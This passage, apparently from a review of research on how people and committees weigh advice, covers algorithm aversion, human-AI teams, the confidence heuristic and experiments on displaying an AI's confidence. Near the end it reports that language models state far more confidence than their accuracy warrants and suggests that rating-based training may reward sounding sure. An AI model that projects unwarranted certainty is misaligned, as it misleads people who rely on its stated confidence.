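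That identical feedback also counts against the idea that people discount advice because they believe they are better than others. Yaniv objects that a general belief in one's own superiority doesn't explain why people respond to how much they know and how good the advice is. So superiority can't be the whole explanation, but people could still have a modest bias on top of otherwise sensible behaviour.

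The most charitable explanation for discounting is that people are reasonably cautious towards strangers. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* gives an evolutionary argument that some preference for our own beliefs makes sense, because other people can mislead us while our own minds work in our interest. Jaquiery tested part of this in a thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*. Participants dated historical events with help from two advisers. They read that one would give the best advice it could and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them, although both produced advice in the same way. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the first adviser and 0.48 if it came from the second.

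Only 17 people remained in that experiment after exclusions, though an earlier version had given the same result. People seem to respond to an adviser's motives. But the advisers' average error was about 8 years, compared with 19 for the participants' first estimates, which would justify giving their advice a weight of roughly 0.85. The participants seem to have given even the trusted adviser too little weight. The students in the rainfall task also discounted advice from a simulated colleague that had no motive to mislead them. Caution about motives can't explain that, though the students may have distrusted the computer for some other reason.

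### Machine advisers and human advisers

Early experiments gave opposite results on whether people trust machines less than they trust other people. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake avoided it even when it was still more accurate than the human alternative, a pattern they called algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than equivalent advice from a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, treats these as opposing tendencies. Both can be true, since the 2015 finding concerns people who had seen the algorithm fail.

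Leffrang, Bösch and Müller note in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023) that algorithm appreciation weakened when people compared the algorithm with their own estimates or were experts in the field. Both conditions apply to most expert committees.

Their own experiment followed people for ten rounds after a visible error. The 87 participants played managers who had to forecast a river's water level and stack sandbags to match. All of them saw the same forecasts, attributed to "an algorithm" for some and "an expert" for the others. The first forecast was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their tokens. The later forecasts were good. Right after the error, people did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and over the later rounds their use of the algorithm grew faster. The mean weights were 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the expert.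 Since everyone saw the bad forecast, the experiment can't show how much the error itself reduced trust. It does suggest that a run of good forecasts restores trust, at least when people see the outcome each time.

The type of task also matters. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. For each study, coders rated how capable people consider AI to be in that situation and how much the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not need personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise, they preferred humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that consumers' resistance depends strongly on context, changes fast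 and often results from the way researchers study it.

Many of the studies in these reviews measure attitudes or choices, and a preference for one adviser is weak evidence of how much weight people give to a particular number. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants made forecasts over 32 rounds. In the rounds with a single adviser, the mean weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Fitting one weight to all the data instead gave 0.55 for the expert, with a confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.71. The gap between the two advisers is therefore much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. When participants saw recommendations from two AIs at once, they kept about a third of the weight on their own forecast, as they would if they weighted the three opinions equally.

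Whether the adviser is a machine probably matters less than it seemed to ten years ago, but the weight people give advice still doesn't follow the benchmark closely. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people relied too much on algorithms when their own insights were more valuable, and too little when those insights were less valuable. The students in the rainfall task made the same error.

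How much people appear to rely on advice depends heavily on what researchers count. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports an experiment in which participants changed their prediction after algorithmic advice in 7% of cases. It also reports that judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. But the 70% includes cases in which the judge would have made the same decision without the tool, while the 7% counts only changed predictions. Neither figure shows whether people gave the advice too little weight or too much.

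### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan reports that combinations worked better when people alone outperformed the AI alone and when the task was to create content. But machine advice is most valuable to a committee when the model judges better than the members do.

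This result follows almost directly from discounting. A judge who gives a weight of 0.3 to an adviser with a quarter of the judge's error variance cuts that variance from 1 to 0.51, as calculated earlier, but the adviser alone has a variance of 0.25. To beat the adviser, the judge would need to give it a weight between 0.6 and 1, assuming independent errors. A combination can therefore be much better than the person alone and still count as a failure in this comparison. The review also reports such an experiment, in which people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but significantly worse than the algorithm.

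The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them tested weaker systems than today's. Stronger models could give more useful advice, but they could also be harder for the human-AI combination to outperform. On tasks where AI overtakes people, the combination has to do better than the AI alone, and it will probably fail more often unless people also give the advice more weight.

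The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a simulation that combined the diagnoses of medical professionals with those of five AI models on more than 2,100 short medical cases. The combination gave better results than either group achieved separately. The diagnoses were combined by rule, so no doctor had to decide how far to trust a machine.

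### Advice from several AIs

People can now easily ask several AI systems the same question, and research on human advisers gives some idea of how they might weigh the answers. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them, so each one counts for less when there are more. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, people heavily discounted the opinions furthest from their own.

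Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered, read each AI's prediction with a short explanation, and answered again. The AIs were simple decision trees, each right in 35 of the 50 cases. People on their own were right 64% of the time.

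Advice from three AIs improved accuracy more than advice from one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. On the reoffending task, the differences between panel sizes were not significant, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. These results are modest, since a person who copied a single AI would have scored 70%.

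When a participant and a single AI disagreed at first, one of them had to be right, because each question had only two possible answers. Participants' final answers in these cases were right 54%, 49% and 46% of the time on the three tasks, about as often as a coin toss would be. They would have done better by following the AI every time, because it was right more often than they were.

Agreement among the AIs had a strong effect on how often participants switched answers. The table gives the share of initial disagreements in which participants switched to the AI's answer or to the majority's answer.

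| Task | One AI | Five AIs, all agree | Five AIs, one dissents | Five AIs, 3–2 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissent significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. Participants still became more accurate on all three tasks after a 4–1 majority. They did not become more accurate after a 3–2 split, and they became less confident on two of the tasks.

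Some of this is sensible. If the five AIs made independent errors and the two answers were equally likely beforehand, a unanimous panel would be right about 99% of the time, a 4–1 majority 93% and a 3–2 majority 70%. A 3–2 split should then carry as much weight as one AI, and a 4–1 majority much more. Participants instead switched less after a 3–2 split than others did after advice from one AI. On reoffending and dating, a 4–1 majority changed their answers about as often as a single AI did. By this standard, participants gave the four agreeing AIs much too little weight when one dissented.

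But the errors were probably not independent, because all the trees for a task learned from the same 500 cases. Wrong advice did the most harm when it was unanimous. When all three AIs were wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating. When only two of the three were wrong, these participants kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) describes the same weakness with human advisers. People undervalue independent opinions that conflict, yet place some confidence in agreement that arises only because the opinions were not independent.

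In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, dissent arose whenever the trees disagreed and was not assigned at random. Such cases are probably harder than the ones on which all five trees agree, so some of the difference between the columns may reflect the difficulty of the cases. In a further study, 88 new participants received advice from three AIs with names, photographs and a conversational tone. Their accuracy and their reliance on the advice were no different.

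### From one judge to a committee

Bailey and colleagues excluded 12 effects from group decisions and 11 from pairs, so their average of 0.39 describes individuals only. A committee can't use this average to predict its own behaviour, or even as evidence that it will discount advice.

Suppose three officials each move 30% of the way to a model's estimate and then average their revised figures. The panel's average has also moved 30% of the way. If the model is as accurate as one official and all the errors are independent, the benchmark weight on the model is 0.5 for each official alone, so each has given it too little weight. The benchmark for the panel of three is 0.25, so together they have given it slightly too much. With twelve officials the benchmark is about 0.08, so the same 30% shift gives the model nearly four times the benchmark weight. If the officials' errors have a correlation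 of 0.5 with one another, the benchmark for twelve rises to about 0.35, and the panel gives the model slightly too little weight.

Experiments with one judge contain no information about that correlation. They also leave out what happens when group members talk, hear each other's reasons for doubting the model, and learn who else doubts it. Most did not even bring the judge and adviser together in person. Of the 129 data sets in the meta-analysis, 111 came from exchanges by computer and only two from face-to-face meetings.

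## Experiments on how stated confidence changes minds

Committee members often don't know how accurate a speaker has been, but they can hear how confident the speaker sounds. Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge is called the confidence heuristic. It can help a group find its best-informed member, but it can also lead the group to prefer an overconfident member to a calibrated machine.

### When following the surest person works

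Thomas and McFadyen (1995) introduced the confidence heuristic as a mathematical model of two people who have to choose together. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with two friends picking a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and much preferred one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably argue for her choice more confidently, so it makes sense for Ben to go along even if she never mentions her sister.

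Thomas and McFadyen showed that, in the model, the heuristic reliably leads a pair to its best joint choice if the two people have common interests and express more confidence when they know more. Common interests matter because they mean that neither person gains by misleading the other. A used-car dealer who sounds certain that a car will last five more years may well know more than the customer, but the customer has good reason not to be persuaded.

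The log-odds calculation used earlier gives the same result. Suppose one official gives "late" an 80% chance (odds of 4) and another gives "on time" 70% (odds of 2.33). If both are calibrated, their evidence is independent and half of all schools run late, the combined odds of "late" are 4/2.33, or 1.7, which is a probability of 63%. With two people, the combined odds always favor the more confident person's answer, so the pair can simply adopt it. This shortcut can fail with three people, because two officials who each give "on time" 70% have combined odds of 5.4, which outweigh a colleague's 80% for "late".

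### Evidence that confidence persuades

Pulford and colleagues tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence persuades others. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-made likeness of the kind that British police use, but in most rounds only one of the two likenesses resembled anyone in the photographs. The partners could talk for two minutes without seeing each other's likeness. Both earned 40p if they chose the right face, 20p if they chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. The other two experiments used an easier task, deciding which of two shapes was closer in size to a third.

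| Experiment | People | Both chose the answer that the strong evidence supported | Both chose another answer | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 56 | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Shapes | 82 | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Shapes, in person or by instant message | 78 | 85% | 10% | 6% |

In a pilot study, people who judged the faces alone found the right one 73% of the time with a good likeness and 7% of the time with a poor one. After students talked with a partner who had the other likeness, the figures were 66% and 60%. The 32% in the table probably exaggerates how often students with a poor likeness persuaded their partners, since even people with a good likeness chose a wrong face about a quarter of the time on their own.

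In one conversation, a student said they were 75 to 80% confident, and their partner answered, "That's a lot higher than me, so let's go 7." But the pairs mostly discussed ears and earrings. With shapes, the pairs had less to describe, and the better-informed student won more often. Pulford and colleagues conclude that people rely on confidence most when reasons are hard to put into words.

The experiments varied the evidence, not the confidence, so better arguments could explain some of the persuasion, especially with the faces. In the third experiment, students who suggested an answer first tended to get their way whether their evidence was strong or weak, and more dominant students were more persuasive when their evidence was weak. The pay scheme also encouraged deference because disagreement earned nothing, whereas a committee member who can record a dissenting vote has less reason to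 give in.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, varied confidence separately from knowledge. College students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the last one they also tended to think that this adviser had been right about more stocks. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), which appears to describe the same research, reports that the advisers evaluated 24 stocks and were right about equally many, yet two thirds of the students would have hired the overconfident one.

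This preference can lead to worse decisions when the choice depends on the probability. Suppose two advisers always pick the same direction and are right 70% of the time. One always states 70% confidence and has a Brier score of 0.21. The other always states 90% and scores 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time. An investor who only wants to know whether to buy or sell loses nothing by hiring the second adviser, but one who uses the percentage to decide how much to invest could lose a lot.

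### What weakens the heuristic

Feedback can expose an overconfident adviser. Pulford and colleagues cite experiments in which people assumed that confidence reflected accuracy until they saw that the speaker was poorly calibrated, and then changed their view. How quickly this can happen depends on how often outcomes arrive. If a colleague always claims 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a wrong answer is six times as likely from them as from someone whose 95% is accurate, and a right answer is about three quarters as likely. After ten outcomes with three errors, the evidence for overconfidence is about 25 to 1. A panel that meets for only one decision can't learn this from its own outcomes, but a department that judges twenty schools a year could do so within months of the first completions.

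On problems with a provable answer, a person who has the solution can sometimes convince others with a good argument, without sounding sure. But confidence can matter on these problems too. Pulford and colleagues cite a study of one such task in which confidence was the only one of five factors that predicted whether people used advice. No proof can settle a forecast about a school before September, so confidence can sway the panel more.

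Some listeners also distrust high confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025, *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*) gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident advisers as more expert, unless the situation suggested that near-certainty was possible. The results held for financial advice, product performance and sports. In Price and Stone's third experiment, people who enjoy thinking preferred the overconfident adviser more strongly, which seems to conflict with this result. But enjoying hard problems and resisting a tempting wrong answer are different traits, so both findings could be right.

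Palmeira and Heath also found that advisers seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next, even if their average confidence is lower. This should help a calibrated adviser with good resolution, such as one that gives 55% for one school and 95% for another. But listeners notice the variation only if they hear several forecasts, and many committees hear only one.

### Pairs that share their confidence

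Sharing confidence can make two people more accurate than either alone. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) had pairs judge faint differences in visual contrast and settle on a joint answer when they disagreed. The pairs needed to communicate to do better, but they did not need feedback about who had been right.

In Bahrami and colleagues' model, each partner conveys the strength of their impression relative to their own typical error, and the pair adds the two values. If *s₁* and *s₂* are the partners' sensitivities (one divided by the typical error), the pair's sensitivity is (*s₁* + *s₂*)/√2. The best possible combination would reach √(*s₁*² + *s₂*²). The table sets the better partner's sensitivity to 1.

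| Weaker partner | Pair that shares confidence | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Equally sensitive partners lose nothing by this method, but when one has less than about 41% of the other's sensitivity, the pair does worse than its better member would alone.

The loss occurs because both partners use the confidence scale in the same way. A partner whose typical error is twice as large says "very sure" about as often as the other, but is right less often when saying it. In this model, if both partners stated calibrated probabilities, the weaker one would sound less sure on average, and adding their log-odds would give the best possible result.

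Bang and colleagues (2017) found that partners tend to match each other's confidence, so that both express certainty and doubt about equally often. Matching works well if the partners are equally skilled and is reasonable if neither knows who is better, but it hides any difference in skill.

Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) compared the weight that partners gave each other's opinions with the weight they should have given. In Denmark, Iran and China, partners weighted each other's opinions nearly equally, however much they differed in skill, even when the researchers told them about the difference or paid them for joint accuracy. Unlike in egocentric discounting, the better partner gave the other's opinion too much weight. The weaker partner gave the better one's opinion too little, as people do with a good machine adviser.

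If people treated a machine as an equal in this way, a person and a much better machine would do worse together than the machine alone. A machine with three times a person's sensitivity would score 3 alone, but the pair would score only 2.83. This would be another possible explanation for Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. However, these pairs were two people judging faint visual patterns, with no reasons to exchange, so the comparison with machines is only suggestive.

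### A calibrated adviser against a confident colleague

Calibrated advisers often state confidence of only about 60% on hard questions. Suppose a model gives 60% confidence to half of its answers and 90% to the rest, and is right at those rates, so it is right 75% of the time overall. An official always claims 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time. A panel that follows whoever is more confident will follow the official on every question and be right 60% of the time, 15 percentage points less than if it had followed the model.

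A panel that takes both stated confidences at face value can favour the less likely answer even if it combines them correctly. When the model gives "late" 90% and the official gives "on time" 95%, the stated odds are 9 and 19, so combining them gives "on time" a probability of 68%. If the panel knew that the official is right only 60% of the time when claiming 95% confidence, it would use odds of 1.5 instead of 19, and "late" would have a probability of 86%. The panel therefore needs the official's track record at least as much as the model's.

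It is harder to say how much weight the 60% forecast loses in practice. In Pulford and colleagues' faces experiment, the better-informed student was noticeably less persuasive when the likely gap in confidence was below about 25 percentage points, though they report this only as a possible trend. By that standard, a 60% forecast would barely move even a completely undecided colleague. Groups may be no less swayed by confidence than pairs. Bloomfield, Libby and Nelson (1996) found that the most confident member disproportionately influences a group's judgment, even when that member is wrong.

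### Showing an AI's confidence on screen

Many AI systems can display a probability beside each answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that people accepted an AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because the cases the AI was unsure about were hard for them too. People can use a calibrated display to decide when to rely on themselves, but this only helps if they know something that the AI does not.

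Another proposed response to people discounting advice is to overstate the AI's confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities in photographs, spotting sarcasm, and guessing incomes from census data. Participants moved a slider towards one of two answers, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then adjust the slider. The average answer of earlier participants stood in for the AI's advice. It was roughly calibrated and more accurate than people on their own, by 26 percentage points on the paintings and by 5 on sarcasm.

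Vodrahalli and colleagues first observed that people changed their answer only about half the time. They trained a model of this behaviour and used it to choose a new way to display confidence. The method multiplies the log-odds of the advice by one number and adds another. This raises the lowest confidence the screen can show without changing the recommended answer. If the added number is 1, for example, advice barely better than a coin toss appears with more than 73% confidence.

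They then recruited 50 new people in the United States for each task and showed each person either the original or the overstated advice. The overstated version raised accuracy and confidence more, especially on the two tasks with the most accurate advice. Among new British participants, it improved accuracy over the original advice by 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities.

This is good evidence that people gave the original advice too little weight. The adviser was better than they were on every task, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The same display would do harm if the adviser were worse than its users. Participants never learned which answers were right, so they couldn't discover the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and isn't yet suitable for practical use. Exaggerating every confidence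 figure also keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't repair the misalignment between human and machine confidence described in the theory section.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a large benefit from what they call calibrated confidence, meaning high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles with five options each, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on half the puzzles, compared with about 26% for people working alone in a pilot study. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels were calibrated and by 2 points when they were reversed.

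In this study, "calibrated" means that the label matched the correctness of each answer. No real system can achieve that, because it would have to detect all its own errors. The simulated AI was also poorly calibrated overall, since its labels matched the truth on 8 puzzles, contradicted it on 7 and were in between on 5. The experiment is better evidence of how strongly confidence labels move people. Participants were much more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice when the AI's confidence was high, and much more likely to reject right advice when it was low.

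Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic comparison in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, using real models and their actual probabilities. They had 150 people say how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity, given a forecast of rain. Another 175 people decided whether to approve loans before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw 20 cases with one of five displays, including the model's original probabilities, a calibrated version, and one adjusted for how people perceive probabilities.

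The adjustment comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In that theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri and colleagues used the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with γ = 0.71, a value estimated from a survey of Americans. It implies that people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. To compensate, the display applies an approximate inverse of the function, which makes high probabilities higher and low ones lower.

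Calibration alone hardly changed the correlation between people's decisions and the model's predictions. Adjusting the calibrated probabilities raised that correlation above every other display in both tasks, except that on loans it was not significantly higher than with the same adjustment to the uncalibrated model. People reported about the same trust in every display except one whose predictions were unrelated to the outcomes.

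Calibration may have had a weak effect because it changed the displayed figures only a little, since the original models were off by only about 9 percentage points on rain and 6 on loans. The method also preserves the ranking of the cases, and a correlation depends mostly on ranking, so it would barely change if everyone became 10 points more cautious. A higher correlation with the model doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and Nizri and colleagues did not report whether the adjusted display led people to approve better loans. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured accuracy directly, so their study is the stronger evidence that an exaggerated display can help with the decision at hand.

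### How an AI's confidence changes people's own

The pair studies suggest that people might match their confidence to a machine's as they do to a partner's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *As Confidence Aligns*, where 270 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and stated their confidence each time. The AI answered 80% of its questions correctly, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

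People's average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and stayed closer afterwards. Their accuracy didn't change. They were right about 64% of the time without the AI's help, so 80% was the wrong level of confidence for many of them to adopt. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision as a peer or made the decision while they watched. Telling people after each answer whether it was right weakened the effect, and their later confidence was no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

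Li and colleagues measured the distance between averages, so someone who became better calibrated by coming down from 95% to 85% also counts as aligned. But *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* summarises the overall result as a shift that worsened calibration for the majority, who were overconfident at the start.

One common way of combining judgments is to take the answer of whichever party is more confident, as Li and colleagues did in the condition where the AI was a peer. The more closely people's confidence resembles the AI's, the less reliably this rule picks out which of them is right. Committee members who use the same AI could have the same problem with each other, because their confidence may drift towards one level regardless of what each knows.

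People's confidence can also rise when the AI displays no confidence figure. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat. In their second study, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive a chatbot's plan or not. Those who received it became more confident in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from the advice, and people who relied on it wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the omission.

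An AI whose confidence influences people's own could also help teach them. The white blood cell experiment described earlier was designed to do this. Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the truth after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 cells without the answers or the AI's predictions, for a bonus that depended on their Brier score. In the second stage, one group saw the AI's overcautious probabilities, another saw the recalibrated ones, and a third saw only its classification.

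The novices' calibration error, the same measure as in the table of advisers at the start, fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and stayed about the same in the other two. The novices were far too certain at first. On the curve that *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* fits to their answers, a stated 95% initially corresponded to a chance of about 70% of being right, and to about 83% after the cautious display. The recalibrated display gave the novices little reason to be more cautious, because it put more than 80% of cells at 10% or below or at 90% or above. Those probabilities were right for a classifier with 94% accuracy, but the novices were right about 70% of the time.

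The cautious display seems to have made people less certain in general. It did not teach them to recognise difficult cells, and their accuracy rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, about as much as in the other groups. A cautious display would therefore not help an official who is well calibrated, and it could worsen the calibration of one who is underconfident. The test took place in the same session as the training, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

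### Hedges in words

Language models usually express confidence in sentences, which can persuade without a number. Pairs in Pulford and colleagues' study coordinated as well by instant message as in person, so written words are enough to convey confidence. Fregosi and colleagues chose labels over percentages partly because earlier studies disagreed on whether 75% counts as high or medium confidence, but readers then have to guess what percentage a label means.

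In a study by Kim and colleagues, summarised by Poelitz and colleagues, answers that began with vague hedges such as "I'm not sure" made people less confident in the AI and less likely to accept its answers, but did not make people more accurate. They apparently became more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike.

Poelitz and colleagues examined what makes a hedge useful. In their task, a person describes puzzle pieces to an AI, which has to find and place them, but the person can't see what the AI has done. They showed 210 people recordings of these exchanges and asked how likely it was that the AI had picked the right piece and how they would respond. With the AI's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction, people accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones.

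When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about some or all of the wrong placements, people accepted only 36% of wrong placements but 74% of right ones. The researchers chose which moves to hedge by checking the true answers, so these figures estimate what perfectly targeted hedges could achieve. In another condition, they hedged according to the AI's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished right moves from wrong ones. People deferred to these hedges without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

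An AI lacks resolution if its hedging doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Like the adviser who gave every school a 50% chance of delay, it gives the reader no reason to accept one answer and reject another. The precise descriptions may be more robust, since a reader who learns that the AI has placed a blue spiral can notice that it should have been pink.

Current models also differ in how they report confidence and how they act. The three OpenAI models tested, the newest being GPT-5.5, asked for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. In the recorded games, the AI assigned its own moves an average probability of 97% but was right 53% of the time. When the researchers separately asked a model to spread its belief over the candidate pieces, its calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.44. Models can evidently give much better-calibrated estimates when asked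 than they volunteer in conversation.

Training may be part of the reason. Developers commonly adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and Zhou and colleagues, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, argue that this can penalise expressions of uncertainty. If the raters use the confidence heuristic, they will reward answers that sound sure, and the models will learn to sound sure whether or not their answers are right. Confidence would then no longer track knowledge, which the heuristic depends on.

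### Three goals for one display

Showing people a model's confidence can help them make a good decision now, help them judge better later, or tell them honestly how uncertain the model is. The experiments above often measure only one of these, and the confidence figure that works best for one purpose can be wrong for another.

An official who puts the chance of delay at 40%, sees a calibrated forecast of 85%, and moves 30% of the way toward it ends up at 53.5%. The right answer, as calculated earlier for independent evidence, is 79%. Overstating the forecast as 99%, or even 100%, would bring the official only to about 58%. Exaggeration therefore does little to correct someone who moves a fixed fraction of the way. It works better on people who ignore advice until it sounds sure enough, as many of Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

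Exaggerating the model's confidence is riskier with a committee, because its members see the same figure but respond to it differently. A member who adopts the advice outright would end up at 99%, far above the right answer. A large panel may also already give the model more than its benchmark weight, as in the earlier example of twelve officials, and exaggeration would increase that weight further.

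If the display is instead meant to teach, and the official is an overconfident novice, the blood-cell experiment suggests that it might have to show figures closer to 50%, perhaps 70% in place of 85%. That would improve the official's later judgments but worsen current ones, because someone who already discounts the advice would then adjust their judgment even less.

Honest reporting requires giving the 85% figure. Anyone who wants to combine the forecast with other evidence, compare it with the cost of temporary classrooms or check the model's record later needs the calibrated figure. Exaggeration probably also works only while people don't know about it. A panel that learns that a displayed 99% means 85% can read it as 85%, and one that finds out through repeated failures may stop listening to the model altogether.

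*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recommends keeping the calibrated probability separate from any teaching signal. The calibrated figure should stay available, and designers should disclose when and why they have altered a figure. For example, a building department could show new officials cautious forecasts while they practice on past school projects, and calibrated forecasts when they decide on current ones.

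## Experiments on groups that receive a recommendation

Few experiments have given advice to a group instead of one person, and their results seem to conflict. Pairs give another person's estimate less weight than individuals do. In a 2023 experiment, groups followed a model's advice more often than individuals did, but in a 2026 experiment, an AI's mistakes misled groups less often than individuals.

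### Pairs take less advice than individuals

The first published experiment on the question is Minson and Mueller's *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012). The Association for Psychological Science's *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence* describes the design. The 252 participants estimated nine quantities about U.S. geography, population and commerce, either alone or in pairs after a discussion. They then saw the estimates of another person or pair and could revise their own. Each of the two rounds had a $30 bonus, less $1 for every percentage point of error.

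Individuals gave the advice a mean weight of 0.323, and pairs gave it 0.195. Pairs were more confident in their first estimates, and in their analysis Minson and Mueller traced the lower weight to this confidence. But the pairs' first estimates were only marginally more accurate, and this advantage was gone by the final round. If the pairs had given the advice as much weight as individuals did, their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate. Pairs were also no better than individuals at judging whether their own estimate or the adviser's was closer to the truth.

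### How much advice a pair should take

In 2013, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt objected that pairs *should* take less advice. Under the 1/(n + 1) rule from the theory section, a pair should give one adviser a third of the weight, while an individual should give half. They recalculated Minson and Mueller's results against these benchmarks.

| Judge | Adviser | Benchmark if all opinions count equally | Actual weight | Shortfall |
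|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | One person | 0.500 | 0.316 | 0.184 |
| One person | Pair | 0.667 | 0.332 | 0.335 |
| Pair | One person | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.142 |
| Pair | Pair | 0.500 | 0.199 | 0.301 |

By this standard, pairs did not fall significantly further short than individuals. The adviser made much more difference. The shortfall was about twice as large when the adviser was a pair, because neither individuals nor pairs gave an estimate from two people noticeably more weight than an estimate from one. People apparently count their own partner as a second opinion but do not count an adviser's partner as one.

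Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the equal-opinions rule assumes independent opinions, which their pairs did not have because the partners had started talking before either had settled on a figure, as people often do at work. The pairs' first estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, compared with 34.4 when the estimates of two people who had worked separately were averaged. Minson and Mueller also calculated that the right answers would have required pairs to give one person's advice a weight of 52.9%, and individuals to give a pair's advice a weight of 47.1%. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%.

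The two teams disagree about ρ, the correlation between the partners' errors. If the adviser is as accurate as either partner and makes independent errors, the pair's benchmark weight on the advice is (1 + ρ)/(3 + ρ), which is a third when ρ is 0 and a half when ρ is 1. Schultze and colleagues had assumed 0, while Minson and Mueller's figures imply a value close to 1. The pairs' actual weight of 0.19 is too low in both cases, so the teams disagreed only about whether pairs underweight advice more than individuals do. With ρ at 0, pairs gave a single adviser 57% of the benchmark weight, close to the 63% that individuals gave. With ρ at 1, pairs gave only 38%.

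### Pairs don't notice when two heads are no better than one

Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, investigated this difference in three studies of 303 pairs and 194 individuals. They suspected that pairs act on a general belief that pairs judge better than individuals, and can't tell when it is false. If so, pairs would take less advice than individuals whether or not their accuracy justified it.

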